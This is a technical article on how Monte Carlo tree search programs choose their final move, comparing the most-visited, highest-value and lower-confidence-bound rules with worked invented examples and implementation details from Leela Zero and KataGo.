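# Lower-confidence-bound move selection in Monte Carlo tree search: effects on playing strength and exploitability

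## How tree search works and how it ends in a move

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method computer programs use to choose moves in games such as Go, chess and Hex. The program looks ahead from the current position along thousands of lines of play, mostly following moves that have looked good so far. Three versions of the method appeared in 2006, one by Rémi Coulom, one by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, and one by Guillaume Chaslot and colleagues. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won the small-board (9×9) Go tournament at that year's Computer Olympiad. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined the search with neural networks, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. According to Silver and colleagues (2016), who built AlphaGo, no program had previously beaten a human professional at full-size Go without a handicap.

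When time runs out, the program has two statistics for each candidate move: the number of times the search went through it (its visits) and the average evaluation of the positions beyond it (its mean value). Most programs play the move with the most visits. The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule instead subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each move's mean value and plays the move with the highest result. The two rules choose the same move when one clearly leads in both visits and mean value. If a move with fewer visits has a higher mean value, they may choose different moves, which may decide the game.

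### One pass of the search

The search stores positions in a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. Each pass of the search has four steps.

1. **Descend.** Starting at the root, the program picks a move by a formula, then picks the opponent's reply by the same formula, and so on until it comes to the edge of the tree.
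2. **Expand.** It adds a new position there. In programs with neural networks, the policy network (the part that proposes moves) gives every legal move in the new position a probability. AlphaGo held off on this step until about 40 visits had gone through a move.
3. **Evaluate.** Early programs played the game out from the new position with random or nearly random moves and noted who won. AlphaGo took the average of such a playout and an estimate from its value network, the part that judges the chance of winning. Its successor AlphaZero dropped the playouts and relied on the network alone.
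4. **Update.** The program carries the evaluation back up the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its mean value shifts towards the new result. The sign flips at each level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Mean values in this scheme usually run from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. AlphaGo resigned when the mean value of its best move fell below −0.8, which Silver and colleagues equate with a 10% chance of winning. After each move, AlphaGo kept the subtree below that move, including its statistics, and discarded the rest. A search therefore often begins with visits from the previous search.

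The formula that steers the descent in AlphaGo goes by the name PUCT, and AlphaZero uses it too. At each position the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's mean value, n is its visit count, and P is its probability from the policy network. N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and AlphaGo used a value of 5 against Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited moves. It shrinks as the move is visited and grows slowly as other moves are visited. The bonus is proportional to P, so the search first tries the moves to which the policy network gives higher probability.

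In an invented example of this effect, c is 2 and the position has 400 visits, so √N is 20. Move A has 299 visits, a probability of 0.5 and a mean value of 0.10. Its bonus is 2 × 0.5 × 20 / 300, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.17. Move B has 19 visits, a probability of 0.1 and a mean value of 0.05. Its bonus is 0.20, for a total of 0.25, so the search chooses B over A for the next pass. If B's mean value stays at 0.05, B gets 15 passes, including that one, before A's total is higher.

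Kocsis and Szepesvári's older formula, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), adds C·√(ln N / n) to the mean value and doesn't use a policy network. Here C is again a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Both formulas give a little-explored move a score near the high end of what it might be worth.

### Why the last choice can follow another rule

That optimism does little harm during the search. If the bonus leads the program to explore a poor move, the program wastes one pass, and that pass shrinks the move's bonus. The program can't correct a poor move this way once it has played it on the board.

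*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022), a paper on AlphaZero-style search, makes the same point formally. No position lies above the root, so no other estimate depends on the root's evaluation, and the search's performance depends only on the move it finally recommends. The paper draws on bandit theory, the mathematics of choosing among gambling machines with unknown payouts. At the root, the search should minimize simple regret, which is the difference in value between the best move and the move the program plays. The rule that chooses the final move can omit the exploration bonus, or turn it into a penalty, without affecting the completed search.

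The case for a penalty is that a move's mean value is an average of uncertain results. Chaslot's doctoral thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), explains that if single results have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n of them has a standard error of about σ/√n. In an even game that ends in +1 or −1, σ is close to 1, so the standard error is about 0.1 after a hundred results and 0.01 after ten thousand. Chaslot warns that with many moves and few results for each, the move with the highest average is probably just the luckiest one. He was writing about how to pass values up the tree, but the warning applies equally to picking a move at the root.

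Those statistics assume independent draws from a fixed source, but results in a growing tree don't meet that assumption. The program finds better replies as it searches, so later results differ systematically from earlier ones. A standard error in MCTS is therefore only a rough guide to uncertainty, and the textbook guarantees don't apply to any final move-selection rule that uses one.

### The four classical final rules

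Chaslot's thesis lists four ways to choose the move. The chapter that lists them builds on several earlier articles, including *Progressive Strategies for Monte-Carlo Tree Search* by Chaslot, Winands and colleagues (2008). The names of the four methods use the word "child" because that is the term for a move at the root of the tree.

- The **max child** is the move with the highest mean value. Playing it is the highest-value rule.
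- The **robust child** is the move with the most visits. Playing it is the most-visited rule.
- The **robust-max child** is the move that leads on both counts. If no move does, the program goes on searching until one does. Chaslot credits this rule to Coulom's work of 2006.
- The **secure child** is the move with the highest lower confidence bound. Playing it is the LCB rule in its early form.

Chaslot defines the secure child as the move that maximises v + A/√n, where v is the mean value, n is the visit count and A is a constant that he set to 4. The plus sign must be a mistake, because Chaslot calls the quantity a lower bound, and adding the term would give an upper bound that favours the moves with the fewest visits. The corrected rule plays the move with the highest v − A/√n. In an even game scored from −1 to +1, setting A to 4 subtracts about four standard errors, which is a severe penalty.

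The four rules can give different answers on the same table. Take a search that ends with these invented figures:

| Move | Visits | Mean value | Margin (4/√n) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,400 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| C | 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The most-visited rule selects A, the highest-value rule selects C and the secure-child rule selects B. The robust-max rule selects no move yet and extends the search. Few programmers would want C, because its lead over A is about one standard error and could easily be luck. The case for B is stronger, because it has thousands of visits and its lead over A is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. The most-visited rule still selects A because it doesn't use the mean values.

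Later versions of the LCB rule keep this structure but replace the fixed constant with an estimate of how much each move's results vary. They usually also require a move to have a minimum share of the leading move's visits before the rule can choose it.

The choice of rule matters only because real searches stop early. With unlimited passes, MCTS with UCT converges on the value of each position under perfect play, and the rules would all give the same move, apart from ties. Chaslot measured no significant difference between the four rules in his Go program Mango once it had enough simulations for each move.

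### Why most programs count visits

The most-visited rule became the usual one, as *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) notes. The visit count measures how much attention a move received rather than how good it is, but the descent formula links the two. A move to which the policy network gives a low probability, or one with no such probability, as in UCT, can collect thousands of visits only if its mean value stays high while the search keeps testing it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that many visits imply a high win rate with high confidence, whereas a high win rate may come with low confidence.

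AlphaGo also played the most-visited move. Silver and colleagues write that this choice "is less sensitive to outliers than maximizing action value", where "action value" means the mean value. They cite earlier work on the Go program Fuego, but a contributor to AI Stack Exchange who followed the reference found no further detail there. For example, suppose a move has one visit and the value network happens to return +0.9 for the position beyond it. The highest-value rule would play that move at once. Under the most-visited rule, the lucky evaluation counts as only one visit, and the move would need many more to be chosen.

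This is a good argument against the highest-value rule, but it is much weaker against the LCB rule, which would also reject a move with a single visit. Silver and colleagues do not discuss the LCB rule. The match version of AlphaGo also considered value, searching for longer when the most visited move was not the highest-value move. This is a softer form of Coulom's robust-max rule.

### Temperature

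A program does not have to play its top move every time. After a search, AlphaZero draws its move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T. T is called the temperature, and it controls how random the draw is.

With the visits in the table above, a temperature of 1 gives move A a 71% chance, B 28% and C 1%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the counts, which raises A's chance to 87%. A's chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, so programmers use "temperature zero" to mean the rule of always playing the most-visited move. The pseudocode for MuZero, a later DeepMind program, sets the temperature to 1 for the first 30 moves of a game and to 0 after that, according to a copy posted by GitHub user davidADSP in 2019. Random early moves give a program that trains by playing itself a wider range of positions to learn from. In a match,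 they mostly weaken play, because the program sometimes chooses a move that it rates below its best.

Temperature zero makes the final choice deterministic for a given set of search statistics, but they may vary between searches. AlphaGo randomly rotated or mirrored the board before each network evaluation and ran many search threads at once. Two searches of the same position could therefore end with somewhat different visit counts, and sometimes with a different move.

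### Strength and exploitability

Developers usually judge a change to the final move-selection rule by its effect on Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran between Go programs, AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 when spread over many machines, a gap that gives the larger version an expected score of about 81% against the smaller. Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, was rated 1,929.

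An Elo rating summarizes a program's results against the opponents it has played, while exploitability describes the worst case. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a fair result, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. A fixed player's exploitability is how much more than the fair result the best possible opponent could win from it. A player with zero exploitability may not beat weak opponents by a wide margin, but no opponent can expect to do better than the fair result against it.

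A program can have both a high rating and high exploitability. In a game that is a draw with perfect play and scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a program might win 99 of every 100 games against a large pool of opponents, which puts it roughly 800 Elo points above them. The same program might always misjudge the position and lose after one strange sequence of moves. If nobody in the pool ever plays that sequence, the rating does not reflect the weakness. An opponent who knows the sequence and can force it wins every game, so the program's exploitability is 1, the maximum for this game.

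Attackers have found weaknesses of roughly this kind in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, because that requires the best possible opponent, which no one has. A successful attack establishes a minimum for exploitability, but a failed attack doesn't establish a maximum, because a better attacker might still succeed.

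## Why the most visited move can be the wrong choice

Visit counts never decrease, so a move keeps the visits it gained while it looked good, even if further search shows that it is bad. The invented position below, scored on the usual scale from −1 to +1, shows how the most visited move can then be the wrong choice.

| Move | Visits | Mean value | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
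| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| B | 300 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| C | 20 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.045 |

For its first 900 visits, A was the best move the program had found, with results averaging 0.54. Then the search found a strong reply for the opponent, and A's next 100 results averaged only 0.14, which lowered its mean value to 0.50. The program switched to B and C, whose mean values rose to the figures in the table before time ran out.

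### The lag in visit counts

Under the most-visited rule, the program plays A, which has 1,000 visits to B's 300. B would need 701 more visits to overtake A, even if A got none in the meantime. The search has made 1,320 visits so far, so it would have to run at least 53% longer for B to be chosen outright.

The formula that steers the search works correctly here. Suppose the constant c in PUCT is 2 and the policy network gave A a probability of 0.74, B 0.25 and C 0.01. The scores for the next pass are about 0.55 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.65 for C. The program would look at C next, and if C turned out badly it would go to B. It has stopped visiting A, but A's earlier visits still count when the program picks the most visited move.

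A's mean value also lags, because nine tenths of its results date from before the program found the strong reply. If the recent average of 0.14 is closer to A's true value, playing A instead of B gives up about 0.42, seven times the 0.06 gap in the table. Programs that keep part of the tree from one turn to the next, as AlphaGo did, can also carry over a lead in visits from an earlier search.

In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, forum user xela traced 100 passes of the search in Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. White had one main reply to a black move, and on pass 52 the program reached Black's best answer to that reply. The network immediately estimated White's chance of winning there at 5.6%. The program needed many more visits to carry this estimate up the tree, because the policy network gave low probabilities to two of the black moves on the way. After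 100 passes, the refuted reply had 79 visits, and the two alternatives that xela charted had six or seven each. With a stronger network, the program discarded one wrong line by pass 7 instead of pass 40 and gave the correct line 69 visits instead of 34. A better policy network therefore shortens the delay, at least in this position.

### The opposite mistake

The highest-value rule avoids the problem of A's old visits, but it plays C, which has only 20 visits. C leads B by 0.06, and B leads A by the same amount. B's lead over A is 5.6 times the standard error of the difference, while C's lead over B is only 1.3 times.

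If C had been the only alternative to B, its lead of 1.3 standard errors would still be mild evidence in its favour. But a root position usually has many little-visited moves, which is the case Chaslot warned about. Suppose ten moves have 20 visits each and are all really worth 0.55, slightly less than B. The highest of their averages will typically be about 0.62. If the ten moves had one visit each and were really worth 0.30, the highest average would typically be about 0.61, and the program would throw away a good position by playing that move.

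Barely explored replies are a bigger worry with C than luck. Its 20 visits are spread over the opponent's possible replies, some of which may have had one visit or none. A averaged 0.54 for 900 visits before the program found the reply that refuted it. A contributor to the forum thread *How does LZ decide which move to play?* makes this case for the most-visited rule, using the example of a move that fails because of a ladder, a chase across the board whose outcome may depend on a distant stone. The program may discover the failure late, and the move then keeps its lead in visits while another has the higher value. But the program hasn't read the other move as deeply, and it may be just as bad. The first move also looked better when the program had read it only as deeply as the other.

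That is a strong argument against C. It is a much weaker one against B, which has 300 visits.

### When visits are a good guide

Visit counts work well when mean values have settled. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the counts are heading towards. At any moment in the search, each move has a target share of the visits, which is approximately

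share = (c / √N) · P / (u − Q)

As before, Q is the move's mean value, P its policy probability and N the total number of visits. The number u lies just above the highest mean value and makes the shares add up to 1. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) interpret these as the shares at which every move has the same PUCT score. The search visits the highest-scoring move, which lowers that move's bonus, so the scores get closer together.

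A move's target share of the visits rises with its policy probability and its mean value, and the policy matters less as the total number of visits, N, grows. When the values don't change, the visit counts follow the target closely. Grill and colleagues prove that with a fixed target and k moves, no move's share of the visits differs from its target by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), which is about 0.15 percentage points for three moves and 1,320 visits.

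Frankston and Howard illustrate the settled case with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one paying +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. PUCT never stops playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With c = 1 and equal policy probabilities, the formula gives a share of about 4% after 1,000 plays and 1.2% after 10,000, so the play counts clearly identify the better machine.

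In the A/B/C position, the values changed late in the search. With the policy probabilities assumed above, the target shares are now about 34% for A, 22% for B and 44% for C, but the actual visit shares are 76%, 23% and 1.5%. Grill and colleagues list this lag as one of three weaknesses of visit counts. They propose choosing moves from the target shares directly, which removes the lag. In this position, C would then be the most likely choice, because their formula has no penalty for uncertainty and treats a mean value from 20 visits the same as one from 1,000.

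The paper's experiments with a modified MuZero also suggest that the lag often does little harm. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, choosing actions from the target shares instead of visits brought no noticeable gain with 50 passes per move and helped slightly with five. These results are averages over whole games, though, so they could hide the harm in positions where the search refutes its leading move just before time runs out, which may be rare. A mistake also matters less in a video game than in Go, where one bad move can lose the game.

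### Simple regret

Simple regret, the cost of a wrong final choice, is the true value of the best option (μ\*) minus that of the chosen option (μ_J):

r = μ\* − μ_J

Suppose that under perfect analysis A is worth 0.14, B 0.55 and C 0.45. Simple regret, the chosen move's shortfall from the best move, would then be 0.41 for A, 0.10 for C and zero for B. Cumulative regret adds up these shortfalls over every trial. It matters to a gambler who pays for each pull of a lever, but not in a game program, because trying a bad move takes no more computer time than trying a good one.

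Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give computer Go as the starting point for their work on simple regret, the difference in value between the best move and the one chosen. They also explain why simple regret suits the problem better than a measure of how often a program finds the best move. A program that plays a move worth 0.54 when the best is worth 0.55 has missed the best move but lost almost nothing. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes a tree search only one move deep as a pure exploration problem, and calls simple regret the least understood measure for such problems.

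The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues shows that the better a method's guarantee on cumulative regret, the higher its worst-case simple regret must be, whatever rule makes the final choice. The theorem covers three or more options that give a reward of either 0 or 1, each with a different probability of giving 1, and it holds for at least one ordering of the options. The trade-off arises because a method with low cumulative regret soon stops trying options that look poor. If the best option gives poor results early on, the method is slow to correct its estimate. UCT uses a formula designed for low cumulative regret, so its search contributes to simple regret before any final rule is applied.

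They then compare final rules after a search by UCB(α), which adds √(α ln t / n) to the average of an option tried n times in t rounds. This is close to what UCT does at a single position. With K options, n rounds in all and α above 1, recommending the most-played option gives an expected simple regret of at most

K/(α − 1) · (n/K − 1)^(−2(α − 1))

The bound shrinks quickly as n grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how close the options are in value. But it applies only when n is at least K + 4Kα ln n / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and a worse one. Payoffs here run from 0 to 1, so the gap of 0.06 between A and B becomes 0.03. With three options and α at 2, the bound applies only after about 340,000 rounds. A second bound has no such condition, but after 1,320 rounds it guarantees only that the expected loss is below about 0.36 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is too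 weak to help choose a move.

Bubeck and colleagues' guarantee is even weaker for recommending the option with the highest average. The bound shrinks at a rate that depends on the gaps between options, and it barely shrinks when they are close. Their bounds therefore favor the most-played option, but recommending the highest average worked better in their simulations, which used 20 options and were run 10,000 times each. They concluded that their bound for the highest average could probably be improved. They did not test a lower confidence bound.

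### Choosing from data that can't grow

When time runs out, the program must choose a move using only the results it has already collected, and it has more data on some moves than on others. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a decision-maker from past records without new experiments, study the same problem. Many of them favour pessimism, which means choosing by a lower confidence bound.

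Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, begin with a case where choosing the option with the highest average fails. The best option always pays 0.5. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.25. If the data contain one result for each of ten such options, there is a 94% chance that at least one has an average of 1, and the rule picks an option with that average. More data don't necessarily help. The paper also proves that for any dataset of 500 or more results, there is a problem on which this rule loses almost 0.3 on average, even though the best option is sampled more than 90% of the time. On the same problem, the LCB rule's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is now the number of results.

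Their analysis shows that choosing the most-played option is extremely reliable if the best option is sampled more than half the time, with an expected loss that falls exponentially with the amount of data. At a sampling rate of two thirds, 100 results are enough to bring the expected loss below 0.3%. If the best option is sampled less than half the time, there is no such guarantee. A has 76% of the visits and B has 23%, so the guarantee applies only if A is the best move. If B is the best move, the most-visited rule still chooses A.

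According to Rashidinejad and colleagues, no setting of the LCB rule is optimal in both cases. With a very large penalty for uncertainty, the rule plays the most-visited move, and with no penalty it plays the move with the highest average. In the A/B/C position, if the rule subtracts L/√n from each move's mean value, where n is the move's visits and L is a constant, it plays C when L is below about 0.36, B when L is between 0.36 and 2.3, and A when L is higher. The secure child rule, the oldest form of LCB, would therefore play A with Chaslot's constant of 4. This repeats the mistake of choosing the most-visited move, which a smaller constant might have avoided.

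Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule is close to optimal, whatever the mix of data, when the decision-maker has to choose in two or more distinct situations from one pooled dataset. A program choosing a move at the root faces only one situation, so the less favourable result for a single situation is the relevant one.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the idea that pessimism is best in general. They consider every rule that adds a multiple of 1/√n to the average. A negative multiple gives a lower bound, zero leaves the average unchanged, and a positive multiple gives an upper bound. Within a wide range of multiples, these rules have nearly the same worst case, because it depends on the option with the least data. They also prove that any rule that is excellent on one problem does far worse than some competitor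 on another.

Even so, their results give a game programmer reason to prefer a lower bound. It does well if at least one good option has plenty of data. That condition is easier to meet than the upper bound's, which requires plenty of data on every worse option so that none is overestimated. If a random set of options gets plenty of data and the rest get one result each, the theoretical guarantee for the lower bound is better than the one for the upper bound with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of options. In their simulations, the fraction of problems on which the lower bound was the best of the three rules grew with k, though with two options it had no advantage over the upper bound.

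The lower bound should perform better in tree search than on a random set, because tree search deliberately gives most visits to moves that look good. The exception is a position where the program has examined all the poor moves thoroughly and the best one hardly at all. In simulations with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues found that the upper bound outperformed the lower bound in such cases. A case like this could arise in tree search if the policy network gave the winning move a very low probability.

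Xiao and colleagues also show why choosing the option with the highest lower bound limits the loss. Suppose each option's true value lies within some margin of its average, and its lower bound is the average minus that margin. The chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most twice its margin below its true value. The loss is therefore at most twice the best option's margin, however imprecisely the program has measured the others. With margins of two standard errors, the rule plays B. If B is best, there is no loss, and if C is best, the loss is at most 0.18.

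### Where tree search breaks the assumptions

That argument holds only if the margins contain the true values, and A shows how they can fail to. Two standard errors either side of A's mean value give a range from 0.49 to 0.51, but its last 100 results averaged 0.14. A has the smallest standard error in the table even though its average is the most out of date. All three bandit analyses assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, which a growing tree doesn't provide.

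The LCB rule stops old visits from deciding the move by themselves, but old results remain in the average and can still lead to the wrong choice. If A's first 900 results had averaged about 0.61 instead of 0.54, its mean value would now be 0.56, the same as B's. The rule would then have chosen A for its smaller standard error, despite the strong reply.

The offline analyses also assume that the amount of data on each option doesn't depend on the results, but in tree search it does. A move with unlucky early results gets few further visits, so its average stays too low, while a move with lucky early results gets more visits, which tend to correct its average. Bubeck and colleagues allow the choice of what to try next to depend on past results, but they still assume that each option has a fixed distribution.

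Most results in a modern program are also estimates from one value network rather than finished games. If the network misjudges a type of position that arises after B, it may do so in most of B's 300 visits. The standard error would be small because the estimates are similar, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. More visits average out random error, but they remove a shared error only if the search goes deep enough to get past the misjudged positions.

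## How programs calculate the bound and choose by it

The LCB rule in modern Go programs gives each root move the score

LCB = Q − z · s / √n

and plays the move with the highest score. Q is the move's mean value and n is its visit count, as before. The standard deviation s measures how widely the move's results vary, so s/√n is the standard error, and z sets how many standard errors the program subtracts.

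With z at 5, move A from the position in the last section has a bound of 0.50 − 5 × 0.20/√1,000, or about 0.468. B's bound is 0.517 and C's is 0.396, so the program plays B. B has the highest bound for any z from about 1.7 to 25.7, so the exact value of z makes little difference here.

Chaslot's secure child rule chose A because it subtracts 4/√n from every move's value, however much the move's results vary. Estimates from a value network vary much less than the results of finished playouts, so that margin equals 20 standard errors for A and 27 for B. Measuring s for each move fits the penalty to the kind of results the program gets, and it also lowers B's penalty relative to A's because B's results vary less.

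### Keeping track of the spread

Storing every result in order to calculate s would take too much memory. The program can instead keep one running total for each move, M, which is the sum of the squared distances between the results and their mean. When a new result x arrives, the program updates the mean and adds to M the product

(x − old mean) · (x − new mean)

The standard deviation, s, is then √(M/(n − 1)). Suppose a move's first three results are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. After the first, the mean is 0.4 and M is zero. The second result shifts the mean to 0.5 and adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to M. The third equals the mean and adds nothing. So s is √(0.02/2), or 0.1, and the standard error, s/√3, is about 0.058.

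This is Welford's method. A program could also add up the squared results and subtract n times the square of the mean, which gives the same M in exact arithmetic. But when a move has many similar results, the two numbers being subtracted are large and almost equal, so rounding errors can make M inaccurate.

Either method stores only one more number per move. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used variance earlier, in the formula that steers the search. He extended mctx, a tree search library, to support such formulas and found that the code needed only minimal changes.

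Running totals stop working if the program revises old evaluations during the search. KataGo does this, so it recalculates each position's value from the positions directly beyond it. According to KataGo's page on its methods, the value is

(U + Σ vᵢ · nᵢ) / (1 + Σ nᵢ)

where U is the network's own estimate of the position, possibly corrected, and vᵢ and nᵢ are the value and visits of each position beyond it, all from the same player's side. If U is 0.3 and the search has looked at two replies, one with six visits and a value of 0.5 and one with three visits and a value of 0.1, the position's value is 3.6/10, or 0.36. Without revisions, this equals the ordinary average over all passes. A program can carry the average of the squared results up the tree in the same way and get the variance by subtracting the square of the mean.

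### The visit floor

If the position also has a move D with five visits, a mean value of 0.60 and a standard deviation of only 0.005, D's standard error is 0.0022. With z at 5, its bound is 0.589. This is higher than B's 0.517, so the program plays D even though it has barely examined it.

D's five results agree far too closely for independent samples. If they were independent and normally distributed with B's standard deviation of 0.15, they would agree this closely about twice in a million tries. Such agreement is unsurprising in a tree search, because the five passes may have followed a single line of play, and the network tends to give similar estimates to successive positions in a quiet line. The small standard error shows that the network's estimates are consistent, which they can be even if the program hasn't examined the opponent's best reply.

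Programmers therefore add a visit floor, so that the program compares bounds only among moves with at least a certain share of the most-visited move's visits. With a floor of 10%, a move in this position needs at least 100 visits, so A and B qualify and the program plays B. It also plays B with any other floor above 0.5% and up to 30%. With a higher floor, B no longer qualifies and the program plays A. At 100%, the LCB rule is the same as the most-visited rule, except when moves tie for the most visits.

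The floor also determines how late in the search the program can still switch to a new move. Suppose A has all the visits when the search refutes it, and every later pass goes to a new move. Under the most-visited rule, the new move needs as many visits as A, so at least half of the search must remain when A is refuted. With a 10% floor, the new move needs only a tenth as many visits as A, or about 9% of the whole search, as long as it also has the higher bound by then. If the program finds a winning move later than that, it won't play it, however good the move's results are.

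A minimum visit count set as a percentage of the most-visited move's count scales with the length of the search, but it gives little protection in a short one. If the most-visited move has 20 visits, a 10% minimum admits any move with at least two visits.

### Leela Zero's multiplier

Leela Zero's release notes for version 0.17 list lower confidence bounds among the improvements to move selection. The trace by xela, who modified the source code to print the program's calculations, includes these bounds. They are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a certain win, but can fall far below 0 when a position has few visits: −999,999 for a position with one visit, about −4,126 and −4,061 for two positions with two visits each, and −18.64 for a position with three. As xela remarks, these numbers mean little until a position has more visits.

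The figures for two and three visits almost exactly match a standard formula, the mean minus t · s/√n, where the multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution. Statisticians use this distribution when they estimate both the mean and the standard deviation from the same small sample. The multiplier is larger when there are fewer results because s is then less reliable. The figures fit a setting at which, for independent and normally distributed results, the true value would fall below the bound once in 100,000 cases. They also imply that the sum of squared distances, M, starts at 0.0001 instead of zero.

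For example, the position with three visits has results of 0.440, 0.699 and 0.444, with a mean of 0.528. M is 0.0440 plus the initial 0.0001, so s is √(0.0441/2), or about 0.148, and the standard error is 0.0857. The multiplier for three results is 223.6, so the margin is 19.17 and the bound is −18.64, as in the trace. The figure for one visit must be a placeholder, because a single result has no spread.

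At this setting the multiplier falls quickly and then levels off:

| Visits | Multiplier t |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31,831 |
| 3 | 223.6 |
| 5 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 300 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 4.29 |

It never falls below 4.26. For well-searched moves, the calculation is therefore close to using a fixed z of a little over 4. The difference shows in the invented position, with all bounds converted to the scale from −1 to +1:

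| Move | Visits | Mean value | Bound with z = 5 | Bound by Leela Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| B | 300 | 0.56 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| C | 20 | 0.62 | 0.396 | 0.368 |
| D | 5 | 0.60 | 0.589 | 0.483 |

Leela Zero's formula ranks B above D even without a visit floor, but it needs both the larger multiplier and the initial 0.0001 to do so. D's bound would be 0.548 with the larger multiplier alone, and 0.575 with the initial 0.0001 and a fixed multiplier of 5, both higher than B's.

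This protection is weak, though. If D got a sixth visit that left its mean and standard deviation unchanged, its bound would rise to about 0.535 and the program would choose it. Six visits are hardly better evidence than five, so a program that uses Student's multiplier still needs a floor on visits.

The formula can also rank a losing move above a winning one when all the moves have very few visits. Suppose one move has two results of 0.10, on the scale from 0 to 1, and another has results of 0.80 and 0.90. The formula gives the losing move a bound of about −225 and the winning move about −1,607. With a multiplier above 30,000, the choice depends almost entirely on how closely the results agree. A relative visit floor does not help because the moves have equal visits. A program can avoid the problem by using the most-visited rule or the mean values until the leading moves have enough visits.

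Besides short thinking times, poor results from the first moves searched can also spread visits thinly. Leela Zero gives an untried move a provisional value, based on the network's estimate of the position before it, and lowers that value as the search tries more of the alternatives. In another position that xela traced, the program concentrated on two white replies until it found good answers for Black. By pass 22 both replies scored lower than an untried move, so the program tried a new one. That reply's score soon dropped too, and on pass 27 the program tried another. If a search spreads out like this at the root, the leader may have a dozen visits and several rivals two or three each, so a 10% floor would exclude none of them.

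### KataGo and the problem of temperature

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo only on games it played against itself. KataGo's configuration setting useLcbForSelection turns the LCB rule on or off. A contributor to the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023) recalled that the program had rated higher in internal tests with the rule on, and advised users to leave it on.

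In the notes for version 1.12.0, headed *New Neural Net Architecture!*, the developers later described a smoother form of the rule that can also handle fewer visits. They report that it makes the program slightly stronger when it searches little.

KataGo's temperature settings complicate the use of a bound, because temperature requires a weight for every move and the LCB rule only selects one move. In the forum thread's settings, the temperature starts at 0.5 and falls towards 0.10 with a half-life of 19 moves. If the weights were plain visit counts, a temperature of 0.5 would give A a 92% chance of being played and B, the move with the best bound, 8%. At 0.10, B's chance would be about six in a million.

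One solution is to ignore temperature and always play the LCB winner, but this removes the variety that temperature is meant to provide. Another is to raise the winner's weight before the draw. If B's weight rises from 300 to 1,001, just above A's, the program still chooses A almost half the time at a temperature of 0.10. Raising it to 1,500 gives B a 98% chance at that temperature and about 69% at 0.5.

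A fixed increase would also make the choice change abruptly. B would keep its original weight, and almost no chance of being played, while its bound was slightly below A's, but would become the favourite once its bound was slightly above. A programmer can avoid this by making the extra weight grow with the gap between the bounds, measured against the margin of error. A tiny change in one evaluation then doesn't change which of two moves with nearly equal bounds is the favourite.

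### Why the bound isn't a confidence interval

Taken literally, the setting that fits Leela Zero's figures means that a move's true value lies below its bound only once in 100,000 cases. No tree-search program can guarantee this, because s/√n doesn't measure the distance between a move's mean value and its value under best play.

One reason is that much of the spread comes from differences between the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a move, and both values are known exactly. The good reply leaves the player with 0.55 and the bad one with 0.95. The opponent would choose the good reply, so the move is worth 0.55. If the search gave 10% of its 300 visits to the bad reply, the mean value would be 0.59 and the standard deviation 0.12. With z at 5, the bound is 0.555, still slightly above the true value. Exploring the bad reply raised the average and widened the spread,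 even though there was no uncertainty about either value.

Results along the same line of play also depend on one another. If any two results for a move have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average isn't σ²/n but

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

For B, with 300 visits, a modest correlation of 0.1 between results multiplies the variance of their mean by 30.9, so the 300 results carry about as much information as ten independent ones. B's real standard error is 0.048, not the nominal 0.009, and subtracting five nominal standard errors subtracts only 0.9 real ones. More visits would barely reduce the error, because it can't fall below σ√ρ, which is 0.047 here. Real correlations vary from position to position.

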